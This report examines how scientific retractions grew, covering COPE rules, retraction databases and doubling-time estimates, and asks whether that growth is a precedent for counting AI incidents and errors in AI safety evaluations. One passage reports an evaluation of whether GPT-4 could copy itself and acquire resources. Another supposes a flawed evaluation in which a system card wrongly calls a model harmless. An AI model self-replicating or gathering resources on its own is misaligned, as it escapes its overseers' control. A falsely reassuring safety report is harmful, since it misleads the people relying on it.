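# Retraction growth in science as a precedent for tracking AI-generated misconduct and AI safety incidents

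## What is a retraction, and what is its counterpart for AI?

A retraction is a public statement by a journal or publisher that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. Retractions are rare, but they are becoming more common. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that journals have retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and that the share of papers retracted has doubled roughly every five and a half years since 1992.

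Retractions give science an unusually long public record of its own mistakes, which makes them a possible precedent for AI. The AI counterpart of a retraction isn't obvious, however, and what anyone can predict depends on which counterpart they choose. AI developers publish claims about how safe their models are, and these claims can be wrong. AI systems also cause accidents, which volunteers, journalists and, more recently, regulators have started to list. It would be useful to know early whether these lists will grow the way retractions did.

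### Retraction, erratum, expression of concern

Most large publishers take their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes COPE's guidelines as the de facto standard. COPE first issued them in 2009 and published the third version in September 2025. Under the *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retraction is for papers whose content or data are so flawed that nobody can rely on the findings, whether the cause is fraud or an honest mistake such as a spreadsheet error. The purpose is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Retraction counts therefore include honest errors as well as fraud, and Venturini and colleagues treat them as a rough proxy for misconduct and serious error together.

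An erratum is a published correction that leaves the paper standing. Journals often call it a corrigendum when the authors made the mistake. Kristin Inman, who manages publication ethics at the American Physiological Society, says in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* that an erratum is appropriate when the error is small, the conclusions are unaffected, and nobody suspects misconduct. In November 2026, the US National Academies delayed a report about corrections and retractions for five days because some citations gave the wrong first names for authors. Staff checked every citation and found that the errors did not affect the relevance of the cited works, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026). In a journal article already in print, mistakes of that size would call for an erratum.

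An editor publishes an expression of concern to tell readers that a paper may have problems before anyone has settled whether it does. COPE recommends one when a credible doubt will take several months to resolve. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it or retract it. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that the notice may stay up permanently when nobody can resolve the doubt.

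A retracted paper normally stays online, labeled as retracted. Taking the text down is called removal. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the American standards body NISO, recommends removal only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy.

### One paper, from first doubt to database

Suppose a medical journal published a paper on a cancer drug in 2023, and two of its images show the same cells but are captioned as different experiments. The steps in this hypothetical case are the usual ones.

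A reader who notices a problem in a paper can write to the editor or post on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, often anonymously. The reader decides only whether to report the problem, and a PubPeer comment doesn't oblige anyone to act. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' findings, points out that COPE does not advise journals to look for complaints online. The Academies' committee wants journals to start doing so.

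The editor decides whether the doubt is credible and asks the authors for the original images. According to *Scientific Misconduct*, the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the editor should follow a procedure such as COPE's and consider informing the authors' institution and funders. The journal can publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

The university separately decides whether anybody committed misconduct, which requires examining intent and blame. It cannot retract the paper, and the editor cannot discipline the author. The two inquiries can also reach different conclusions. COPE's *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity* (2024) allows that a paper may need correcting even if the institution does not uphold the charge.

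Guidelines differ somewhat on whether an editor should wait for the university's investigation before deciding on a retraction. ICMJE describes an editor who finds out the result of the investigation and retracts if it proves misconduct. COPE's 2025 guidelines tell editors that a pending investigation is no reason to delay. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* project agrees with COPE, recommending that editors conduct their review separately from the university's and that the two sides share their findings. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that COPE should have said this more plainly, because in most cases the editor can act without the university's findings.

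COPE gives the editor the final decision on whether to retract a paper, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher may help investigate, make a recommendation and co-sign the notice. This arrangement is meant to limit the influence of business interests on what stays in the record. Authors cannot veto a retraction. ICMJE prefers that they sign the notice, but accepts the editor as sole signatory if they won't. The notice must give the reason for the retraction and a full citation of the paper, and the journal must link the paper and the notice to each other.

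An editor can also retract hundreds of a journal's papers in one decision if they came from a paper mill, a business that produces fraudulent papers or sells authorship of them. In these batch retractions, COPE wants each notice to identify the paper as one of a group affected by the same manipulation. Authors who had no part in the fraud should get a fresh review before the notices are published.

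Journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem, so researchers can't measure exactly how long they take to act on it. Researchers can measure the time from publication to retraction, which is typically about 2.4 years in the figures that 文 reports. COPE asks for retraction "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. The National Academies set targets of 4 weeks for assessing the concern, 12 weeks for having a notice or a decision in progress, and 25 weeks for closing most cases.

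The invented paper now has a notice on the journal's website, but somebody has to collect the notice before anyone can count it. The publisher is supposed to register it with Crossref, a non-profit through which publishers share their papers' bibliographic records, but many publishers don't. The journalists Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus, who founded the blog Retraction Watch in 2010, spent several years building their own list. They opened it to the public in October 2018 with more than 18,000 items going back to the 1970s, Taylor reported in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*.

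Crossref bought the Retraction Watch Database in September 2023 and made it free to use. It paid $175,000 at the start and agreed to pay Retraction Watch $120,000 a year, rising by 5% annually, to maintain it. Gaps in Crossref's own records help explain the purchase. Publishers had themselves registered about 14,000 retractions with Crossref, while the database held 43,000. Allowing for overlap, the two sources together held about 50,000, so publishers had registered fewer than a third of the known retractions (Crossref, 2023).

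The database's staff make the decision at this last step. They search PubMed and publishers' websites, take tips from readers, and check each entry by hand. An entry includes the date of the paper, the date of the retraction and one or more reasons from a fixed vocabulary; Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page lists all the fields. With both dates, researchers can group papers into publication cohorts (all the papers of one year, whenever their retractions come) and work out retraction incidence, the share of a cohort that journals later retract. Crossref's interface now combines the publishers' notices with Retraction Watch's, so a careless user could count the same retraction twice. Crossref's sample record, for example, lists a single retraction of 22 April 2023 once from each source.

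Publishers also differ in practice despite sharing a rulebook. Oppenlaender compared ten publishers and found rates from 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which describes its own threshold for retraction as "extremely high", had 354 retractions, 98.3% of them related to one incident. It also keeps removed works in an archive closed to the public, so outsiders can't check what is there. Retracting a paper is a person's decision, so the count depends on how readily people make it.

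### The terms on the AI side

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to help judge whether it is safe to release or use. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for instance, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found it ineffective at both. OpenAI published this result in the GPT-4 system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety evaluations at release.

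An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which is Incident 8 in the AI Incident Database. An incident database is a public collection of such events, compiled mostly from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that Sean McGregor started this one with aviation in mind, where reporting accidents had helped make flying safer. Another model was cybersecurity's shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of more than 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 reports. Several newspapers may cover one crash, so anyone counting has to specify whether they mean incidents or reports.

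Definitions of an AI incident vary too. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a narrower definition, in which an incident has to lead to harm and something that "could plausibly lead" to an incident is a hazard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two. A self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody is an incident by the first definition and seems to be a hazard by the second. In practice, these collections also include stories that describe no single event.

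### Three things that need separate treatment

AI-generated misconduct is fabricated text, data, images or references that somebody produces with an AI system and presents as research. Existing retraction procedures can handle it because an editor can retract the published paper. COPE's 2025 guidelines list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction, along with paper mills and fictitious authorship. If anything, this ground is too broad for counting AI-generated misconduct, since a researcher might use AI without disclosing it and still fabricate nothing.

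Errors in safety evaluations are a harder case. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, a bug in the scoring script marks successful attacks as failures, and the system card reports that the model is harmless. The developer has then published a false claim, with a title and a date, and could retract it publicly as a journal would. But there is no independent editor to make that decision, because the developer ran the test, wrote and published the card, and is selling the model. COPE gives editors the final say to keep such interests out of the decision. Evaluations published as conference papers or preprints are a partial exception, because the Retraction Watch Database covers those too, as Typefi's *What is the Retraction Watch database?* notes. System cards on company websites have no such registry.

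An AI incident is an event, and nobody can retract an event. The company can apologise, or fix the software, or recall the cars; the car still ran the light. What a database editor can do is record it. (An editor can also correct the record, if the newspaper got the story wrong. That is a correction to the database and leaves the question of what the AI system did where it was.)

This affects what a rising count means. When Crossref announced its purchase, it called retractions "a sign that academic publishing is doing its job". That is partly right, since each retraction means somebody found a flaw and acted on it. A new entry in an incident database means something went wrong, or nearly did, and a journalist heard about it. More retractions could therefore be good news, but more incidents are hard to read that way, except as a sign of better reporting.

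Incidents are also harder to count than papers, which each have one identifier. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or one for every family, and they can't say when it began. A simpler problem is the same system failing repeatedly in the same way. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, 2022) proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of an incident already on file. That keeps the list readable, but the number of incidents then depends partly on how the editors group them.

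### The argument by precedent

Put as strongly as it reasonably can be, the argument from retractions to AI has four premises.

1. Correction starts rare. When a field begins to correct its mistakes in public, it corrects very few of them.
2. A public registry makes the corrections countable, by collecting them in one place with dates and reasons.
3. The counts then grow exponentially, at a roughly constant rate *g*, so that they double every ln 2 / *g* years.
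4. The growth rate tells us something about the underlying problem, that is, about how common the flaws or harms are.

The conclusion is that corrections of AI's failures, now few and scattered, will grow exponentially once somebody registers them properly, and that their doubling time will be informative about how AI is going wrong. This follows only if AI also resembles science in whatever drives the growth. Applying the conclusion to incidents is a further stretch, because incidents are events rather than corrections.

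The 0.12% in the first premise is the share of all papers that journals retract, not the share of flawed papers they retract. Calculating the second share would require knowing how many papers are flawed.

The word "then" matters in the second and third premises. The Retraction Watch Database opened in 2018, but the growth that Venturini and colleagues measured starts with papers from 1992, so the registry can't have started that growth. It could cover earlier decades because journals had already published dated notices that its staff could find. Incident databases can use newspaper archives in a similar way. A registry of errors in safety evaluations could go back only as far as developers had published dated corrections. Where they hadn't, part of its early growth would only reflect the start of record-keeping.

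The argument depends most on the fourth premise, as some simple arithmetic shows. The number of retractions from a given year's papers is *N* × *q* × *d*, where *N* is the number of papers published, *q* the share with a flaw serious enough for retraction, and *d* the chance that somebody finds the flaw and an editor acts on it. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Dividing by *N*, which is known, therefore removes the growth of science and leaves the growth of *q* plus the growth of *d*. For AI incidents, hours of AI use would replace *N*, but outsiders seldom know that figure. A doubling time of 5.6 years is a growth rate of about 12% a year. The retraction counts would be the same whether all of that growth came from *q*, because serious flaws became more common, or from *d*, because more of them were caught.

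## How fast have retractions grown?

Most counts of retractions don't account for the number of papers published, so they mix the growth of retractions with the growth of science. Venturini and colleagues account for it using an October 2025 snapshot of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. They kept articles from journals and conference proceedings with a known publication year, which gave them more than 107 million works from 1992 to 2021. OpenAlex marks about 31,000 of these as retracted, based on the Retraction Watch Database.

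The analysis counts retractions by the year a paper was published. Counting by the year of retraction would instead show when editors were busiest, and one publisher's clean-up can dominate a year. The drawback of counting by publication year is that journals have had 33 years to retract a paper from 1992 and only about four to retract one from 2021. The analysis stops at 2021 because the median lag from publication to retraction is about two years for papers of the last decade. Some papers from 2021 will probably still be retracted, so the method may understate the growth a little.

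### Fitting a curve to thirty years

The model predicts each year's retractions as the number of papers published, *N*, times incidence. In logarithms, log(expected retractions) = log *N* + log(incidence). The log *N* term is called an offset, and its coefficient is fixed at one. Doubling the number of papers therefore doubles the expected retractions if incidence stays the same, and any growth beyond that has to come from incidence.

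Retractions come in clusters, because an editor who finds one fake paper may find fifty more. Venturini and colleagues therefore modeled the counts with a negative binomial distribution instead of the simpler Poisson distribution, which assumes that retractions happen independently and has a variance equal to its mean. The variance of the negative binomial is μ + γμ², where μ is the mean and γ measures the extra scatter. They estimated γ at 0.04. In a year with 1,000 expected retractions, the standard deviation is about 200 under their model, compared with about 32 under a Poisson model. Using a Poisson model would have made the margin of error on their doubling time far too narrow.

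They then compared three possible trends in incidence, with *t* as the number of years since the start:

- constant, where incidence = *a*
- linear, where incidence = *a* + *bt*
- exponential, where incidence = *a* × e^(*gt*)

Only the exponential trend has a fixed doubling time. Incidence has doubled when e^(*gt*) = 2, which happens after ln 2 / *g* years.

Venturini and colleagues chose between the trends using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of years (30) and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the trend. A lower score is better. The first term penalizes complexity, and each extra parameter adds 3.4 points to the score. The constant trend has two parameters (its level and γ), and the other two trends have three each. Venturini and colleagues then converted the scores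 into weights that add up to 100%, and the exponential trend received 100.0%.

This result is weaker evidence for exponential growth than it sounds, because BIC only ranks the models it is given. Doubling every 5.6 years from 1992 to 2021 is a 36-fold rise, so a constant could not fit and a straight line was unlikely to. The comparison did not include a curve that flattens out, or one that jumps when a large publisher retracts many papers at once.

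The estimated doubling time is 5.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 6.0. About 0.03% of papers from the whole period were later retracted, compared with 0.12% of papers from 2021.

Venturini and colleagues also calculated the share of authors publishing in a given year who had at least one retracted paper from that year. This share doubled every 5.7 years (5.1 to 6.4). (One sentence in the appendix gives 5.6 years and an interval of 4.2 to 8.7, but the appendix's table agrees with the main text.) They regard the match between the two measures as strong support for a system-wide process. The support seems weaker than that, since both measures use the same retractions and would tend to rise together anyway.

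### Why another estimate is 3.3 years

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (PNAS, 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues found that the number of retracted articles doubles every 3.3 years and the number of articles with PubPeer comments every 3.6 years. The number of all publications doubles every 15.0 years.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two figures measure the same thing. The 3.3 years refers to the number of retracted papers, and the 5.6 years to their share of all papers. Because incidence is one quantity divided by another, its growth rate is the difference between their growth rates:

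- retracted papers: ln 2 / 3.3 = 0.210 a year
- all papers: ln 2 / 15.0 = 0.046 a year
- incidence: 0.210 − 0.046 = 0.164 a year, and ln 2 / 0.164 = 4.2 years

The figures in Richardson and colleagues imply that incidence doubles every 4.2 years. A doubling time of 5.6 years is a growth rate of 0.124 a year, which is 0.040 lower. Allowing for the growth of science closes slightly more than half of the original gap.

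Both teams plotted retracted papers by year of publication, so the way they assigned papers to years can't explain the rest of the gap. The choice of time window doesn't seem to explain it either, although growth may have been faster in some periods than in others. Venturini and colleagues tried five other windows, and their per-paper estimates ranged only from 5.4 to 6.1 years. The longest came from starting in 2002 instead of 1992, so a later start moves the estimate further from 4.2 years. Faster growth in the number of publications in Venturini and colleagues' data would also slow the growth in retractions per paper, but to close the whole gap, publications would have to double every eight years, nearly twice as fast as Richardson and colleagues report.

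The difference more likely comes from the records themselves. Richardson and colleagues downloaded 47,387 retraction records directly from Retraction Watch in March 2024, while Venturini and colleagues relied on OpenAlex's label and left out works of other types. Such choices can remove many records. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) started with 55,237 items from the Retraction Watch Database and kept 39,468. They excluded items that were not retractions, were clearly not due to an author's error, concerned papers that had since been republished, or had no match in Scopus, a large index of journals.

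Missing records lower the count of retractions, but they change the growth rate only if the share missing changes over time. If every cohort loses 30% of its retractions, the doubling time stays the same. To produce a gap of 0.040 a year over twenty years, one dataset's coverage would have to fall by more than half relative to the other's. That is a large change, though conference papers might account for some of it. At 45 conferences of the engineering society IEEE between 2009 and 2011, more than 10% of the papers were retracted, and bibliographic databases cover conference proceedings unevenly. A cluster of retractions like this changes the slope of a fitted line if it falls near one end of the period, but barely affects it if it falls in the middle. Running both methods on the same records would show how much of the gap comes from the data.

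*Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides a third pair of growth rates, from the Web of Science, a more selective index of journals. Retracted papers rose from 140 for the 2000 cohort to more than 11,700 for 2022, or 22.29% a year, while publications grew by 6.24% a year. Converted from compound annual rates to the continuous rates used above, these are 0.201 and 0.061. The difference of 0.141 a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.9 years for the share of papers retracted.

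| Source | Retracted papers double every | All papers double every | Incidence doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | 3.3 years | 15.0 years | 4.2 years (calculated) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3.4 years (calculated) | 11.5 years (calculated) | 4.9 years (calculated) |
| Venturini and colleagues | – | – | 5.6 years (fitted) |

The estimate from Zhou and colleagues depends on only the first and last cohorts, and the last has the most retractions of any. With half as many retractions in 2022, the same calculation would give a doubling time of more than six years. The fitted estimate uses all thirty cohorts and is the best single figure of the three. However, its confidence interval of 5.1 to 6.0 years covers only the scatter around one curve in one dataset, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. A doubling time of four to six years better reflects what is known.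 Over ten years, incidence would grow about threefold at the slow end of that range and more than fivefold at the fast end.

Zhou and colleagues report an overall retraction rate of 0.12% for all papers from 2000 to 2024, which is easy to confuse with the 0.12% that Venturini and colleagues report for the 2021 cohort alone.

### Whether the growth rate is stable

Venturini and colleagues call their estimates stable across time windows, which is reasonable for papers, with doubling times of 5.4 to 6.1 years, but not for authors. The doubling time per author was 5.2 years for 1992–2017, 6.5 years for 1997–2021 and 8.3 years for 2002–2021. The interval for the last estimate, 7.5 to 9.4 years, doesn't overlap with the interval for the full period. Over twenty years, a doubling time of 5.7 years produces an 11-fold rise, and one of 8.3 years a 5-fold rise.

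The exponential trend was still clearly the best fit in every window, so the author data show growth, though it was slower in the more recent windows. This may be because retractions have accumulated among authors who already had one, which would raise the share of papers retracted faster than the share of authors with a retraction. Venturini and colleagues don't test this.

Growth has also paused at least once. BioEdge (2025) summarises an older analysis of Retraction Watch's data, in which the retraction rate doubled between 2003 and 2009 and then levelled off at about 4 papers in every 10,000. A doubling in six years is close to the fitted curve, but a forecast based on the plateau would have greatly underestimated later growth.

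Growth may be accelerating in more recent cohorts. The doubling time of retractions per paper is 5.9 years for 1992–2019, 5.6 for 1992–2021 and 5.4 for 1992–2022, though these differences are small enough to be noise. Venturini and colleagues also see a possible acceleration in 2019–2021 when they inspect the curves by eye. They warn that if there was a short-lived shock in those years, their single doubling time would combine two different patterns.

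Papers published in 2022 add to the suspicion. Zhou and colleagues count about 12,000 retractions among them, more than for any other publication year. Richardson and colleagues found 5.6 million articles in OpenAlex for 2020, which at their growth rate would be about 6.2 million for 2022. Roughly 0.19% of the 2022 papers would then have been retracted, while the fitted curve, continued from 0.12% in 2021, predicts 0.14%. This is only a rough check because it combines two datasets.

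Totals by date of retraction went up sharply and then came down. The record year is 2023. Venturini and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 retracted articles, which Nature published before the year was over. Zhou and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2025, have since put the number of retraction notices at:

- more than 14,000 in 2023
- more than 10,000 in 2024
- more than 9,000 in 2025

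These are probably the best current totals, because the platform that compiled them collects notices from the journals' websites. It covers only English-language publications, so the true numbers are somewhat higher.

RetractBASE, another open database, has lower totals. Its *2025 insights* reports 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024, which implies about 8,400 for 2024. RetractBASE compiles its records from other databases, and some retractions from 2025 may not have reached them yet, according to the report. The report also suggests that mass retractions in 2024 made the 2025 total look low by comparison.

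The growth of Retraction Watch's database fits better with the higher figure for 2025. The database held more than 55,000 retractions in February 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025) and more than 63,000 in January 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). That is an increase of roughly 8,000 in ten and a half months, or about 9,000 a year. This estimate is rough because both totals are rounded and staff may add old retractions late. The database's 64,000 entries also include some corrections, expressions of concern and reinstated papers (Bradford, *Rising Retraction Rates*, The Scientist, 2026).

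Annual retractions fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025. If they had doubled every 3.3 years, they would have risen from 14,000 to about 21,000. The fall doesn't show that the long rise has ended, because 2023 was unusually high. The publisher Hindawi retracted thousands of papers that year, and Bradford describes a spike of almost 8,000 retractions in the health and basic life sciences alone. A single publisher can also account for a large share of retractions in a more ordinary year. Springer Nature retracted 2,923 papers in 2024, according to Retraction Watch, which is more than a quarter of the total in Zhou and colleagues' count.

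### Differences between fields, countries and publishers

The worldwide doubling time combines groups with very different trends. The table gives some of Venturini and colleagues' estimates for 1992–2021. To avoid double counting, they split each paper among its topics when comparing fields, and among its authors' institutions when comparing countries.

| Group | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval |
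|---|---|---|
| **Fields** | | |
| Computer science | 2.8 | 2.4–3.5 |
| Engineering | 3.7 | 3.2–4.3 |
| Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology | 5.0 | 4.5–5.7 |
| Psychology | 7.9 | 6.2–10.7 |
| Medicine | 10.8 | 9.7–12.1 |
| **Countries** | | |
| China | 3.5 | 3.0–4.1 |
| Russia | 4.3 | 3.1–6.8 |
| India | 5.3 | 4.3–7.1 |
| Australia | 10.0 | 7.4–15.8 |
| **Publishers** | | |
| IOP Publishing | 2.7 | 2.2–3.7 |
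| Hindawi | 3.3 | 2.5–4.9 |
| Taylor & Francis | 4.4 | 3.8–5.1 |
| Elsevier | 5.9 | 5.2–6.9 |

The exponential trend received more than 90% of the BIC weight in 24 of the 26 fields. The exceptions are nursing, where a constant rate fits best, and veterinary science, which has too few retractions to be sure which trend fits best. Medicine has one of the largest retraction totals but nearly the longest doubling time, so a large total doesn't imply fast growth.

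Retractions have grown fastest in computer science, where the incidence in 2021 was about 4.5 times the worldwide figure. Venturini and colleagues advise caution because computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings, and a database that includes a conference's retracted papers but misses many of its sound ones will show too high a rate. The data from Zhou and colleagues offer a partial check because they come from journals. Electrical engineering and computer science together had 34 retractions per 10,000 journal papers, about 2.9 times the average and ten times the rate in physics. Uneven coverage of conferences may therefore exaggerate the retraction rate in computer science, but it doesn't fully explain why the rate is high.

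Even within a field, retractions can jump too suddenly for an average or a constant doubling time to describe. In human-computer interaction, Zhou and colleagues found 5 retracted papers from 2018 and 1,626 from 2022. The 2022 figure is 47% of everything the Web of Science lists under that topic for the year. Most of these retractions involved fake peer review.

Retraction incidence has also grown at different rates in different fields. If each field keeps growing exponentially at its own constant rate, worldwide growth speeds up, because the fastest-growing fields account for more and more of the total. Suppose two fields publish the same number of papers and start with the same incidence, which then doubles every 2.8 years in one and every 10.8 years in the other. Their combined incidence doubles about every 3.6 years in the first decade and every 2.9 years in the second, although neither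 field has changed its pace. Some worldwide acceleration would therefore be expected even without a new shock.

Venturini and colleagues examined the 21 countries that published most in 2021. They found strong support for steady exponential growth in retractions both from 1992 and from 2000 in only five: Australia, China, India, Poland and Russia. Starting in 2000 instead of 1992 lengthens the doubling time from 5.3 to 7.0 years for India and from 10.0 to 16.6 years for Australia, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 years for China.

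In the United States, incidence rose for a time and has since been flat or falling. In Germany, it fell overall across the three decades. The United States has the third-largest number of retracted papers, but only because it publishes so much. Its incidence in 2021 was about a fifth of the worldwide figure. China and India were each about 4.5 times that figure.

Retractions have become concentrated in fewer countries. From 1992 to 2021, the number of countries producing 90% of all papers rose from about 25 to nearly 40, while the number accounting for 90% of retracted papers fell from about 15 to fewer than 10. China accounts for half of the records in RetractBASE.

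Worldwide incidence can rise without any country's incidence rising, if countries with high rates publish a growing share of the world's papers. At the 2021 rates, moving 10% of world output from a country like the United States to one like China would add about 0.05 percentage points to worldwide incidence, which was 0.12%. Part of the measured growth may therefore reflect this shift between countries, because dividing by *N* corrects only for growth in the total number of papers.

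Retraction growth varies about as much between publishers as between fields. A constant rate fits best for Lippincott Williams & Wilkins and for Medknow. Venturini and colleagues name Nature Portfolio and Oxford University Press as publishers whose incidence is now flat or falling. The evidence for Oxford is mixed, because in their appendix they also fit exponential growth to its papers, with a doubling time of 8.1 years. By 2021, two or three publishers accounted for half of all retracted papers, so the worldwide growth rate can change noticeably if one of them decides to investigate its back catalogue.

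## Does the growth mean more misconduct or more detection?

Before a flawed paper becomes a retraction, somebody has to notice the flaw and an editor has to act on it. The chance *d* in the earlier formula covers both steps. Separating them gives:

retractions = flawed papers × share detected × share of those acted on

Suppose scientists publish 1,000 seriously flawed papers in a year, readers notice and report the flaws in 20% of them, and editors retract 30% of the reported papers. That makes 60 retractions. There would be 120 if scientists published 2,000 flawed papers, but also if readers reported 40% of the flawed papers, or if editors retracted 60% of the reported ones.

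The growth rates of the three factors add, so we can't tell from the total alone which of them is growing. Incidence could even have grown 12% a year while misconduct fell, for example if flawed papers became 5% rarer each year and detection improved by 17%.

Detection can improve only until every flawed paper is caught, but it had plenty of room to improve between 1992 and 2021. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey by Bik, Casadevall and Fang of more than 20,000 papers from 1995 to 2014, which found improperly duplicated images in 3.8% of them. At least half of these cases looked deliberate. If we assume for illustration that 1.9% of all papers have always been that bad, journals would have retracted about 0.2% of the bad papers from 1992 and about 6% of those from 2021. Better detection and stricter editors could have produced the whole 36-fold rise without any increase in misconduct.

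### Why journals retract papers

The best-known evidence for misconduct comes from Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*. They classified all 2,047 research articles that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, listed as retracted in May 2012:

- fraud or suspected fraud: 43.4%
- duplicate publication: 14.2%
- plagiarism: 9.8%
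- error: 21.3%

The rest had other or unknown causes. Misconduct of some kind therefore accounted for 67.4%.

Earlier studies had found more error than fraud, largely because they relied on retraction notices. Authors often write these notices themselves and have little reason to confess. Fang and colleagues also consulted news reports, Retraction Watch and the files of the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. These sources changed the apparent cause in 158 cases. In one case, the notice listed flaws in carrying out the experiments and analysing the data as the cause, but a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication.

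*A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) found a much smaller role for fraud. Of the 3,631 notices that gave a reason, 20% mentioned alleged research misconduct, while 47% involved publishing misconduct, mainly plagiarism and duplicate publication. The survey covered all fields and relied on the reasons stated in the notices, so its result conflicts less with that of Fang and colleagues than it appears to. A more recent study, *Retractions in Rheumatology*, is closer to Fang and colleagues, attributing 287 of 381 retractions (75.3%) to at least one form of misconduct.

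These percentages describe only the papers that journals retract, and journals could have retracted the same mixture at any overall rate, so they don't show that misconduct has become more common. Fang and colleagues did find that the share of papers retracted for fraud had risen nearly tenfold since 1975. But that share also depends on detection and on editors, and Fang and colleagues name better detection as one cause of the rise. The first visible rise in retractions came after the United States set up a federal office for research integrity and passed a law protecting whistleblowers in 1989.

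### The case for stricter journals

Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued that retractions were growing because editors and researchers had become better at dealing with bad papers. Much of the argument rests on a comparison with errata in the Web of Science. Since 1980, retractions had grown by about 20% a year as a share of all records, while the share of errata had not grown measurably. Fanelli reasoned that if scientists were cutting more corners, small mistakes should have increased at least as fast as serious ones.

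Fanelli also found that the proportion of journals retracting papers grew nearly 25 times as fast as the proportion publishing corrections. Among journals that retracted at least one paper, retractions per journal rose by less than 1% a year. On this view, more misconduct should have given each of those journals more papers to retract. Allegations to the Office of Research Integrity nearly doubled between 1994 and 2011, but the proportion of its investigations that ended in a finding of misconduct did not increase.

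The number of retractions per retracting journal is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the average journal retracts 0.1 papers a year and retractions happen independently. About 9.5% of journals will then retract something each year, with an average of 1.05 retractions each. If the number of fraudulent papers doubles and nothing else changes, about 18% of journals will retract something, with an average of 1.10 each. So if fraud doubled, the main change would be that more journals retract papers, which is the pattern Fanelli attributes to stricter editors.

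The Office of Research Integrity covers only research funded by the US health department, so it would be unlikely to notice a paper mill selling to doctors in China. Fanelli acknowledges that limits on how many cases the office can process may have held down the number of misconduct findings.

The lack of growth in errata is harder to dismiss, but it also counts against one version of Fanelli's own explanation, that readers became more careful in general. More careful readers would have found more small mistakes too. The remaining explanations are specific to serious cases. Either fraud became more common, people became better at finding fraud in particular, or editors became more willing to retract papers they would once have left alone.

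Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, used the same 2,047 retracted articles and concluded that both authors and journals had changed their behaviour. The earliest article retracted for plagiarism dated from 1979, and the earliest retracted for duplicate publication from 1990, so journals had begun to retract papers for more kinds of offence. This raises the share of misconduct that leads to retraction, even if misconduct itself does not increase.

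Their evidence about authors is more ambiguous. Authors with only one retraction wrote 46.0% of the retracted papers in 1972–1992 and 63.1% in 1993–2012. Steen and colleagues took this as a sign that it had become easier to publish flawed work. However, these authors were more likely to have had a paper retracted for plagiarism, duplication or error. Their growing share could therefore be another result of journals retracting for more reasons.

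Steen and colleagues also suggested that the rise might be ending, and that the retraction rate could fall once editors had worked through a glut of old cases. Their model assumed that journals retract every paper that deserves it within 200 months. But the rate has kept growing, so a one-time backlog can't explain the long rise, although continuing improvements in detection still could.

### Does a shorter lag mean better detection?

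If people now find bad papers sooner, the lag between publication and retraction should fall, and it seems to have fallen a great deal. Venturini and colleagues found a median lag of about 21 years for papers from 1992 and about 2 years for papers from the last decade. They concluded that at least part of the growth in retractions reflects better identification. Steen and colleagues had earlier found an average lag of 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 and 23.8 months for later ones.

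Much of this fall could be an artefact, because papers in recent cohorts have had less time to be retracted. By the end of 2025, a paper from 2017 could have a lag of at most eight years. If journals retracted papers from every cohort at the same steady pace for 33 years, the median lag observed in 2025 would be 16.5 years for papers from 1992 and 4 years for papers from 2017, even with no change in detection.

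The same problem affects *Retractions in cancer research*, which reports an average lag of almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for 1995–2004 and 2.3 years for 2005–2014. Newer papers have had less time to be retracted, which shortens their average lag. A fairer test would compare the share of papers from each period that journals retracted within, say, three years of publication.

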